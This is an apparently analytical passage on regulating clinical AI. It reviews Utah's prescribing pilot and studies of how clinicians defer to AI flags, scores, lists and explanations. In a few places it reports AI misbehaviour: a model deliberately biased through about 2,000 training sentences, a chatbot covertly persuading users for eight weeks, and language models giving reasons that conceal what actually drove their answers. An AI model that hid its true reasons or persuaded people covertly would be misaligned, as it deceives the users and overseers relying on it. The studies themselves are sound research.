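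The comparison with doctors is weak because software may be excellent at one task and poor at a closely related one. A medical licence is broad because a person who passes the exams in one field can usually be trusted not to make absurd mistakes in the next. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce therefore asks the FDA to avoid claims of general "competency" and to test specific tasks, such as gathering relevant information or recognizing when a patient needs more urgent care. It wants the criteria for the FDA's two-axis grid to weigh the harm of telling patients to seek care they don't need as well as the harm of failing to send them when they do. It also warns that sharp category lines on the grid would encourage manufacturers to design around the boundary instead of the risk. Critics make much the same complaint about the exemption for CDS.

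A licensing body would also have to choose a pass mark, and the calculation above suggests that no single mark would suit every doctor. Software that is right 85% of the time could help a newly qualified doctor by recommending treatments, but could make a specialist perform slightly worse than if it had only shown her flags.

RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Gottlieb has since proposed separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He wants Congress to write them so that the law neither treats these models as commercial devices nor leaves them unregulated. Three experts whom RAPS interviewed support the plan. It makes sense for hospitals that have enough staff and patients to test a model properly, but it would not help Dr. Lund if she works in a small practice and buys her software from a company.

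### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah has gone furthest in letting software decide. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and a licensing agency can agree to relax a state rule for one company for a limited time. In autumn 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which software diagnoses acne in adults and prescribes creams and gels for it. This is the "automatic order" from Dr. Lund's clinic, the most directive of the seven displays.

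Utah limits the harm by limiting the software's task. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the software can't prescribe pills of any kind and must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant, breastfeeding or severely affected. The office is generally less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo, regardless of how the software words its output.

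Physicians check the AI's prescriptions less as Utah's pilot goes on, although the published accounts differ on the details. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes Nolla's plan, while the state describes the stages it uses for such pilots.

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy |
|---|---|---|
| First | A physician approves every prescription, for 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve every prescription |
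| Second | The software prescribes, and a physician reviews the prescriptions daily afterwards, for 500 patients | Physicians review prescriptions weekly afterwards |
| Third | A physician reviews a sample each week | Physicians audit at least 10% each month, plus every reported adverse event or disagreement |

To leave the first stage, the software must agree with the physicians at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and never miss a condition that should have stopped it. Nolla reports that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its software's recommendations in real cases.

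Agreement is a poor measure of accuracy if the physicians see the software's choice first. If the software is wrong in 8 cases out of 100 and the physicians notice half of the mistakes, they will agree with it 96% of the time, and it will pass. The more the physicians defer to the software, the higher its score. The state could avoid this by having them choose a treatment before they see the software's choice, but it has not said in its published answers whether it does this. The requirement of no missed stops is sounder, but even if the software misses none in 300 cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%.

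In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about an earlier pilot, in which software from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The office also now requires 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs before that group can move to lighter review. The original terms required only 250 across all drugs, so a group could have advanced without a physician checking any of its cases.

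The pilot may also conflict with federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that a state can waive its own rules but not the FDA's. She asks whether Nolla's software is a medical device and, if so, whether the FDA authorized it before the pilot began. The state says only that its pilots do not interfere with the FDA's authority. The CDS exemption would do little to help Nolla, because it covers software that supports a clinician, and patients use Nolla's software directly.

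Utah also requires every prescription to carry a human physician's name and licence, even in the later stages, when the software sends it out before any physician has looked at it. The state wants somebody to answer for mistakes, and it publishes the arrangement. But a doctor who saw only the prescription could reasonably assume that the physician named on it had chosen the treatment.

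## Do clinicians defer less to flags, scores and lists than to recommendations?

Defenders of the restriction, critics who suspect laundering, and people who want software to state its conclusion all make assumptions about how much the form of an output matters. Testing those assumptions requires giving similar people the same output in different forms, and few researchers have done that with clinicians.

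### Calls to a crisis hotline

The best evidence that wording matters comes from an experiment by Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*. They recruited 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada, and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis hotline, all about men in a mental health emergency, and chose each time between sending medical help and calling the police. Participants were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

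One group, the baseline, saw only the summaries. The other four also saw advice from GPT-2, an early language model that the researchers had trained further in two versions. The biased version was much more likely to suggest the police if the man was African-American or Muslim, and the unbiased version was not. (About 2,000 short example sentences were enough to create the bias.)

Each version came in two wordings. The prescriptive one read "our model thinks you should call for police help", and the descriptive one "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". When the model favoured medical help, the prescriptive groups saw a recommendation to send it, while the descriptive groups saw no flag. *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions* (Nadis, 2022) reports that participants did not know the advice could be biased.

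Without advice, neither the clinicians nor the non-experts treated the men differently by race or religion. Among clinicians who saw biased recommendations, the odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. Clinicians who saw biased flags showed no clear difference by race or religion.

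Adam and colleagues also estimated how strongly the advice affected the decision. The odds ratios below compare calls where the model suggested the police with calls where it did not. A ratio of 1 means no effect. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Advice to call the police | Clinicians | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation, biased model | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) | 3.82 (2.66–5.48) |
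| Flag, biased model | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) | 0.99 (0.69–1.43) |
| Recommendation, unbiased model | 2.74 (1.76–4.25) | 2.87 (1.95–4.21) |
| Flag, unbiased model | 1.57 (1.04–2.38) | 1.18 (0.80–1.73) |

Suppose a clinician calls the police in 30% of the cases where the model does not suggest it. A ratio of 2.82 would raise that to 55%, 1.57 would raise it to 40%, and 0.87 would lower it to 27%.

Presenting the advice as a flag also seems to have weakened the influence of the unbiased model. An unbiased flag had no detectable effect on the non-experts. If the unbiased model's advice was useful, they lost most of the benefit. But the experiment can't show whether the advice was useful, because the calls had no agreed right answer. "Unbiased" means only that the model treated the groups of men alike. So the study measures how much the advice influenced people and whether it made them discriminate,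 but it can't provide a harmful or helpful switch rate.

### Whether the flag really made the difference

Adam and colleagues analysed each group separately and did not directly compare the two wordings in their main results. This matters because an effect can be statistically significant in one group but not the other even when the groups barely differ.

The published intervals allow a rough test, since each group consisted of different people. On a logarithmic scale, a 95% interval spans about 3.92 standard errors, which gives standard errors of 0.227 for the biased recommendation and 0.216 for the biased flag. For clinicians, the gap between the two wordings is then

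$$z=\frac{\ln 2.82-\ln 0.87}{\sqrt{0.227^2+0.216^2}}\approx 3.8$$

A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments, so the wording almost certainly changed how clinicians responded to the biased model. The same calculation for the unbiased model gives about 1.8, a value that large would arise by chance about 7 times in 100. The flag probably reduced the influence of the unbiased model's advice too, but the evidence for this is weaker.

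The results are only weak evidence for a further claim that defenders of the restriction would like to make, that a flag helps clinicians tell good advice from bad. Clinicians responded to unbiased flags and ignored biased ones, but the difference between 1.57 and 0.87 is borderline ($z$ is just under 2). Adam and colleagues also offer another explanation. The biased model suggested calling the police more often, and clinicians may have found it unreasonable to call them that often. If so, they discounted the flag because it kept appearing, and they might do the same to an accurate flag.

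The comparison has another weakness. Participants in the prescriptive groups saw one of two opposite instructions, to call the police or to send medical help, while those in the descriptive groups saw either a flag or no message. This difference may explain part of the gap between 2.82 and 0.87. Showing "no sign of violence" when there was no flag would have made the test fairer.

The flag was also nearly the same as the decision, because the instructions tied calling the police to the risk of violence. Anyone who believed the flag should have called them. Two messages so close in meaning had surprisingly different effects. Nadis reports Adam's explanation that an instruction leaves little room for doubt, while a description leaves participants room for their own interpretation. That is plausible, but some participants may have paid less attention to the flag. "Raised cardiovascular risk"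 leaves Dr. Lund more to decide than the hotline flag did, unless her clinic requires a drug for every flagged patient.

Finally, the experiment was an online task about a choice that is not strictly medical, although hospital staff do decide when to call guards or restrain a patient. Participants could ignore a flag without consequences, whereas a doctor who ignores one in a clinic may face some, like the endocrinologist with the flagged thyroid nodule. Flags may therefore have more influence at work than they had in this experiment.

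### How far doctors follow a wrong conclusion

The value of a weaker display depends on how much clinicians defer to a stronger one. A 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues suggested that they defer a great deal. The purported AI product gave each image a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks, which also guides what to do next. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that moderately experienced readers' accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% when the category was wrong, almost as low as that of inexperienced readers. Long experience gave more protection, but still not a lot.

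Researchers have since run similar tests with language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial from the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output critically. Half could consult unaltered ChatGPT recommendations, while the other half could consult recommendations with errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial.

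The physicians with error-free advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, and those with flawed advice in 76.1%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 18.3 percentage points. That gap is an average over six cases, and the flawed advice contained errors in only three of them. If it did no harm in the other three, it lowered accuracy by about 37 points in the cases with errors. The physicians who received it had just been trained to spot such errors.

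Physicians in the comparison group received correct advice in every case, so the difference between the groups combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of correct advice. This makes the harm look larger than it would in a comparison with physicians who used no software. The trial also can't distinguish physicians who abandoned a correct diagnosis from those who never reached one.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did record first answers. They had 46 physicians from 21 countries each answer 16 dermatology questions, then showed them a language model's answer and the sources it cited. The wrong answers were ones the model actually produced. When a physician was right and the model wrong, the physician gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%). When the physician was wrong and the model right,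 the physician accepted the correction in 110 of 171 cases (64%). The physicians' overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The calculation of when a recommendation beats a flag used invented rates of 50% and 70% for recommendations. Replacing those with these measured rates, while keeping the invented rates for flags, lowers the break-even accuracy from about 82% to about 78%.

A study of hoarse voices found a lower rate of harmful switches. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 32 ear, nose and throat clinicians guessed the cause from recordings and basic patient information, before anyone had looked at the larynx. One to two weeks later, they saw their first answers again beside a card with the software's proposed category. They switched from a right answer to the software's wrong one in 24 of 102 cases (24%).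 Their accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points when the software was right and fell by 8.7 when it was wrong. Some of the changes may come from a second look at the case, because every clinician worked without the software first.

The same software also produced an alert for possible cancer or precancer. The alert, which used a deliberately low threshold, caught 30 of 35 such lesions, while the proposed category alone identified 26. The clinicians never saw the alert, so the study can't show whether they would have treated a flag differently from a category. But it does show that a flag can differ from a conclusion in more than wording, because this one reflected a different judgment about which mistakes matter most.

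The harm from deference also depends on how often the software is wrong. In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the model was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. With its help, pathologists corrected 477 of their unassisted diagnoses and made 32 worse. Twelve of those 32 met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting the model's error. If all 12 were among the 120 wrong outputs, the harmful switch rate was at least 10%, and higher if the pathologists would have got some of the 120 wrong anyway. Because the model was so rarely wrong, even a 50% rate would have done little harm compared with the 477 corrections.

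In the mammography study, by contrast, 30% of the test suggestions were wrong, and in the Pakistani trial the group given flawed output saw errors in half its cases. Experimenters need that many errors to measure deference with a few dozen doctors. If errors were that common in practice, doctors might learn to distrust the software, but if they met only one a month, they might stop looking.

These studies show that stated conclusions can mislead trained doctors, by amounts that vary widely from task to task. None of the studies included a group that saw the same output in a weaker form, such as a flag or a score, so they don't show that a weaker form would have misled doctors less.

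### Scores

A bare number can mislead experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample, first alone and then with the software's estimate in view. The software made no recommendation. The researchers classed each estimate as right or wrong by whether it fell on the correct side of a 25% threshold, and counted switches between the two.

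In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts changed their answer, crossing the threshold to agree with the software. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a right answer in 38, so by this measure seeing the software's number did slightly more harm than good. The researchers put the rate of automation bias at about 7% (38 of 560), but the 560 include estimates where the software was right, so the rate of harmful switches when it was wrong must be higher. Time pressure did not change this 7% rate but appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

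The experts had to produce a percentage, and the software gave them one, so the score was itself an answer. When Dr. Lund sees "18% over ten years", however, she still has to choose a treatment, and the software has only estimated a risk. A score probably has more influence the closer it comes to answering the doctor's question.

The best comparison for a treatment decision comes from two studies of real care at a hospital in Utrecht, described in *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018). Both used software that predicted which surgical patients would have nausea and vomiting after an anaesthetic. The software was only moderately accurate. Given one patient who would be sick and one who would not, it gave the higher score to the patient who would be sick about 68% of the time.

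In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 79 physicians, who treated more than 12,000 patients over two years, either to see the predicted risk on their screens or to work as usual. Those who saw the risk gave significantly more anti-nausea drugs, but their patients were no less likely to be sick. In the second study, the screen showed the risk and a treatment recommendation based largely on international guidelines. This time the physicians' prescribing changed more, and fewer patients were sick.

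Kappen and colleagues believed this was the first comparison of the two formats for one prediction model in one setting. It favours stating the conclusion, but it was not randomized. The second study compared the periods before and after the recommendation appeared. Of its 42 senior physicians, 34 had taken part in the first study and had received its results, which may have changed their habits. Kappen and colleagues still think the recommendation is the more likely cause, because the change in treatment was large and the changes in both treatment and outcomes followed the predicted risk.

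In interviews and a survey, the physicians said the score was hard to use because they normally made this decision by intuition, and combining a probability with everything else they knew took effort during a busy operation. That fits the worry that seven minutes is too short for Dr. Lund to use an output that leaves the conclusion to her. However, nausea drugs are a favourable case for recommendations, since an unnecessary dose usually does little harm. Neither study measured what the physicians did when the software was badly wrong about a patient.

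Recommendations also did reasonably well in a simulated emergency. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 surgeons, physicians and advanced practice providers 12 timed cases of injured children and asked them to decide whether each child needed a life-saving intervention, either a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. Participants worked through some cases without software, some with a display that organized the relevant information, and some with a similar display plus a recommendation. The researchers controlled the output and occasionally made the recommendations wrong.

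Participants made more correct decisions with the information and the recommendation than with no software. The improvement with the information alone was not statistically significant. The two displays did not differ significantly from each other, so the study doesn't show that the recommendation made the difference, though with 35 participants it may have been too small to detect a moderate gap. The recommendation also came at the end of each case, when many participants had already made a provisional decision, so it often worked as a check on their thinking. Some liked this, while others thought the recommendations lacked nuance and could bias them.

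Outside medicine, researchers are still proposing this comparison. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an economics experiment on how people combine AI advice with their own beliefs, suggests that future work test an explicit recommendation against a calibrated probability.

### Ranked lists and similar past cases

In 2022, the FDA claimed that a single output leads to more over-reliance than a list, but it cited no test of this. The nearest evidence comes from research on skin cancer and radiology.

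Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, had 302 people from 41 countries, most of them dermatologists or dermatologists in training, diagnose images of pigmented skin lesions. There were seven possible diagnoses. The participants answered first without help and then with one of several displays. Three of these came from the same image-recognition model:

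| Display | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| A probability for each of the seven diagnoses | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% |
| A single probability that the lesion was malignant | No improvement |
| Similar past images, with their known diagnoses | No improvement |

The past images required the most work from participants, who had to judge for themselves which ones resembled the new lesion. Participants spent an average of 16.5 seconds per case with the images, compared with 4.6 seconds with the seven probabilities, and they opened fewer of the images over time. Doctors can keep their own judgment simply because they stop using a display. Tschandl and colleagues caution that a better-designed image display might have helped. The malignancy score failed instead because it did not distinguish among the malignant conditions or among the benign ones.

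The seven probabilities were in effect a ranked list, and the participants treated the top entry much like a single answer. When they changed their minds, they almost always moved to the diagnosis with the highest probability. If their own diagnosis differed from the software's top one, they tended to keep it only if the software ranked it second or third. The least experienced participants changed 26% of their answers, and the experts changed 15%.

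In a follow-up with 155 participants, Tschandl and colleagues rearranged some of the probabilities so that a wrong diagnosis came first. The median participant gained 9.5 percentage points in accuracy with the ordinary display and lost 6.3 with the altered one. Participants at every level of experience were vulnerable. A list does not stop clinicians from following the software's mistake. The study can't show whether a single answer would have misled them more, because no participant saw one diagnosis by itself.

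Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, came closer to testing the FDA's claim. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without software or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. One group saw a single diagnosis, another a ranked list of the five most likely diagnoses, and a third step-by-step reasoning.

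When the software's leading diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the list gave the same wrong diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was also wrong. Those who saw the single diagnosis did so in 25% to 31% of cases. By the FDA's reasoning, radiologists who saw the list should have repeated the error less often.

These results don't show that lists are worse, because the groups saw different advice as well as different formats. GPT-4 produced a new output for each format. Its single diagnosis was wrong in 5 of the 20 cases, and the first item on its list was wrong in 7. The additional errors may have been in harder cases or more believable. The researchers also did not record the radiologists' answers before showing them the advice, so the figures include radiologists who would have made the same mistake without it. Each item on the list also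 came with a short justification, which made the output more than three times as long as the single diagnosis.

Spitzer and colleagues also looked only at the cases in which the software was right in every format or wrong in every format. In these cases, the radiologists with the list were right 95.8% of the time, those with the single diagnosis 89.6%, and those without software 77.6%. Because accuracy with the software was so high, it must have been right in nearly all of these cases, so we can learn little from them about how people handle its errors. Over all 20 cases, neither the list nor the single diagnosis clearly improved accuracy compared with having no software.

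No published trial appears to have properly tested the FDA's claim by comparing how clinicians respond to the same wrong answer shown alone and at the top of a list. The agency still based a rule about an entire category of software on that claim for more than three years.

Such a trial would not have to be large. Suppose doctors give up a right answer half of the time when they see a wrong one alone, and 35% of the time when they see it at the top of a list. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the trial would need about 170 decisions in each group in which a doctor starts out right and sees a wrong answer, and somewhat more because one doctor's decisions tend to resemble each other. (Spitzer and colleagues collected 2,020 decisions, though in most of them the software was right.) The researchers should also vary whether the right answer appears further down the list. If it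 does, it reminds Dr. Lund of what she first thought. If all five entries are wrong, the list may make the first one look as if it had been chosen by careful comparison.

### Influence that people do not notice

Some critics fear that a flag or a ranking could be more dangerous than a recommendation because people don't notice its influence. An experiment on political opinions offers a rough comparison. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered American voters to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same period and then had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly.

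In this setting, at least, the one open conversation moved opinions about ten times as much as the eight weeks of covert argument (0.36 standard deviations against 0.034). Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 21 percentage points with the open conversation and about 1 point with the covert argument.

This is only weak evidence about Dr. Lund's clinic. Participants were forming opinions on a policy, with no right answer and no patient waiting. The chatbot's purpose was also hidden from its users, whereas a doctor can see a flag on a screen. The covert group also received very little persuasion. Even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage economic conversations, basic income never came up for 40% of the group. If the covert argument affected only the other 60%, its effect on them was about 0.057 standard deviations, still less than a sixth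 of the open conversation's effect.

A smaller experiment in the same project is closer to clinical software, because participants could not easily avoid the subject, just as Dr. Lund can't easily avoid what is on her screen. The researchers paid them to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a favourable picture of it and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, nearly half the effect of the open conversation about basic income, and 0.101 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

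## Does showing the evidence help people catch the software's errors?

Criterion 4 requires that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation, whatever form the output takes. This is supposed to add another protection, but it depends on doctors noticing when the software's reasons are bad.

A display can only expose errors that leave some trace in it. If Dr. Lund's screen lists Mr. Doyle's four values under "Start a blood-pressure drug", she can catch a mistyped blood pressure by measuring it again. But the list would not show her that the software gave smoking too little weight, or that his record left out the ibuprofen.

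Designers can show the software's reasons with its conclusion, show the evidence without a conclusion, or have the software present arguments for both sides. Researchers have tested all three, though not equally well.

### Conclusions with explanations

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. They judged two cases without help and six with a model's ratings, and the researchers had deliberately biased the model in three of those six. Half of the participants also saw a heat map of the areas of the X-ray behind each rating.

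Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is a sign of age. A clinician who realized that the model was relying on age could have ignored the rating.

| What the clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
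|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered about a fifth of the accuracy that clinicians lost when they used the biased model, though this could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the study doesn't rule out a useful effect. But a heat map only shows which parts of an image influenced the model's prediction, and the clinician has to infer why. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. The software's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, but the further gain was not significant.

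Written reasons should be easier to check. Spitzer and colleagues found in their experiment that radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without software and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis. They conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the software's mistakes.

Their figures only partly support this. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning repeated the error in 30% of cases, about as often as those who saw the single diagnosis (25% to 31%). When GPT-4 was right, the difference was larger, with radiologists agreeing in 91% to 94% of cases if they saw the reasoning and 81% to 90% if they saw the single diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right in one more case out of 20 when it reasoned step by step. Showing the reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether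 GPT-4 was right, but this seems to come mostly from radiologists accepting correct diagnoses.

The radiologists also don't seem to have checked the reasoning closely. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis through a faulty explanation, they agreed with it 94% of the time, slightly more often than when the explanation was sound. (Some of them probably recognized the diagnosis from the scan and didn't need the explanation.)

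Chanda and colleagues made sure that their physicians reviewed the evidence, by asking them to rate whether each source that the software cited supported its answer. The ratings were closely related to whether the physicians changed their minds:

| | At least one source seemed to support the software | No source did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, software right: switched | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
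| Physician right, software wrong: switched | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Most physicians gave up a right answer when a source seemed to support a wrong one. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the ratings at random, so physicians who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. But switching was usually reasonable. When physicians disagreed with the software and a source seemed to support its answer (left-hand column), the software was right in 121 of 144 cases. The physicians ended up right in only 101 of these, so they would have done better by always switching. Even with no supportive source, the software was right in 50 of 75 disagreements. Reviewing the sources protected the physicians from some errors but also led them to reject many correct answers.

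*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* showed physicians a model's answer and then its reasoning. Seeing the reasoning did not reduce the effect of biased answers, though the estimate is extremely imprecise.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

The weights in Dr. Lund's calculator explain its result exactly, because the calculator adds them up to get that result. If she removes smoking from Mr. Doyle's inputs, the total drops from −1.5 to −2.2, as the 0.7 beside "smoking" implies, and his risk drops from 18% to 10%. A language model's explanation is more generated text, which may not describe what produced the answer. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it describes what produced the answer, and merely plausible if it only sounds right.

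*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models reason, describes experiments in which models changed their answers when researchers reordered the options in a multiple-choice question. The models then gave logical-sounding reasons that didn't mention the order. When researchers supplied an answer as a hint, models often invented a derivation for it without mentioning the hint.

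Medical tests of faithfulness delete part of the evidence or reasoning and check whether the model's answer changes. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes one by Afolabi and colleagues, who removed the steps of a model's reasoning one at a time and counted a step as a cause only if the answer changed without it. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) includes a similar test of three leading commercial models on medical questions and reports systematic unfaithfulness. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) warns that a model can answer a clinical question correctly while citing concepts that don't govern its answer. Deletion tests can be too strict. If two findings would each justify a drug, deleting either one changes nothing, even if the model used both.

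An unfaithful explanation matters less if Dr. Lund treats it as an argument she can check against a guideline than if she wants to know whether the model took a shortcut. The heat maps that Jabbour and colleagues used at least highlighted the bones. A language model with the same bias might attribute its pneumonia rating to the patient's cough and fever, and the clinician would have no sign that age was the real reason.

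### Evidence without a conclusion

If people skim the reasons because the answer is already on the screen, leaving out the answer might make them read the reasons more carefully. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested this by asking members of the public which of two meals contained more of a nutrient. Each fact, such as avocados being high in fat, was relevant to three questions. Participants answered one unaided, another with help from a simulated AI, and a third unaided to show whether they had learned anything. Gajos and Mamykina tested each kind of help in a separate experiment with 221 to 268 participants.

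In the table, 0 means no improvement on the first question and 1 means the participant corrected every mistake. The last column gives the learning score for questions without AI help, where participants found out only whether they had answered correctly.

| Help from the AI | Improvement with help | Learning | Learning without AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
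| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of help improved decisions, but participants learned from the AI only when they had to draw the conclusion themselves. Gajos and Mamykina repeated the explanation-only experiment with new participants and got the same result. This is good evidence for the defenders' claim that withholding the conclusion keeps people thinking, and suggests one way to limit the loss of skill.

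However, the simulated AI was always right, so the experiments can't show whether people who think more also catch more errors. The explanations also nearly gave away the answer, since anyone who reads that avocados are a significant source of fat can guess which meal to pick. People who enjoy thinking hard learned more from the explanations than people who don't (0.39 versus 0.26).

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), participants judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. They could search the web themselves, and most groups also had an AI assistant that searched for evidence, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The assistant was more accurate than people overall, so the main analysis covers the 280 sentences about which it was least confident. It was right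 on only 60.5% of those, less often than people working alone.

Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of the assistant's output or none of it. When the assistant had judged a sentence correctly, people who saw search results and quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided people. When the assistant was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for unaided people, which was not a significant difference. People who also saw the reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the assistant was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong.

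Evidence alone was the only display that helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. This supports the restriction more directly than any of the medical studies. It also partly answers the critics who worry about software selecting what people see. Search results without the selected quotations made no difference, so the assistant's selection was the useful part. (The quotations were verbatim, so participants didn't have to worry that the assistant had invented them.)

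The advantage depended on the software and on the people using it. On sentences where the assistant was more confident, some displays that added to the evidence did better than the evidence alone, which fits the argument that accurate software should state its conclusions. By a later round, the participants had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped them, and the full display, with verdict and confidence score, made them less accurate. If experienced doctors are like these practised fact-checkers, withholding the verdict might keep the software from reducing their accuracy without improving it.

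Clinicians can also read a recommendation into a display that doesn't contain one. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) describes a clinician who compared a patient's predicted risk on diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) with the predicted risk under no treatment, and thought the AI was suggesting diuretics. Dr. Lund's list of options has the same structure, with 9% beside the drug and 10% beside stopping smoking. Other clinicians ignored predictions they couldn't make sense of.

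Clinicians may find evidence easier to use if it calls for a judgment they already know how to make. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) follows the developers of a tool that predicts cerebral palsy from videos of infants. The developers had assumed clinicians would want technical explanations of the model. After watching clinicians work, they thought of marking the parts of the video that raised the predicted risk, so that clinicians could rewatch them and decide whether they agreed.

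### Arguments on both sides

In an AI debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. AI safety researchers proposed this as a way for people to supervise software with more knowledge than they have. Experiments usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for the wrong answer about half the time.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the subject and half were sceptical. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 participants across five experiments on unfamiliar scientific topics such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft.

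| | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

People also abandoned right answers less often with debate. In the COVID-19 study, people who started out right changed to a wrong answer in 12% to 20% of debates, depending on how confident they had been, compared with 27% to 41% of sessions with the single adviser.

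But an adviser that is wrong half the time is worse than anything a clinic would buy. Rahman and colleagues' breakdown allows a rough estimate for better ones. When the adviser argued for the truth, 89.6% of the people who were already right stayed right, and 74.7% of those who were wrong switched. Starting from 61.4% accuracy, that gives 0.614 × 0.896 + 0.386 × 0.747, or about 84%. When the adviser argued for a falsehood, the same calculation gives about 38%. For an adviser that is right in a share $q$ of cases, people's final accuracy is therefore

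$$0.84q + 0.38(1-q)$$

This reaches the debate's 70.1% when $q$ is about 0.70. If people responded the same way to a better adviser, one that was right more than 70% of the time would beat the debate. Debate is useful mainly when the software's reliability is unknown or not very high.

Carro and colleagues found a large improvement, but it started from a low base because they balanced the groups so that about half of the participants began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. An accuracy of 57.6% is still not much better than guessing on a question with two answers. Confident participants did better. In a pooled analysis, those who were at least 85% confident after a debate (just over a quarter) were right 75% of the time.

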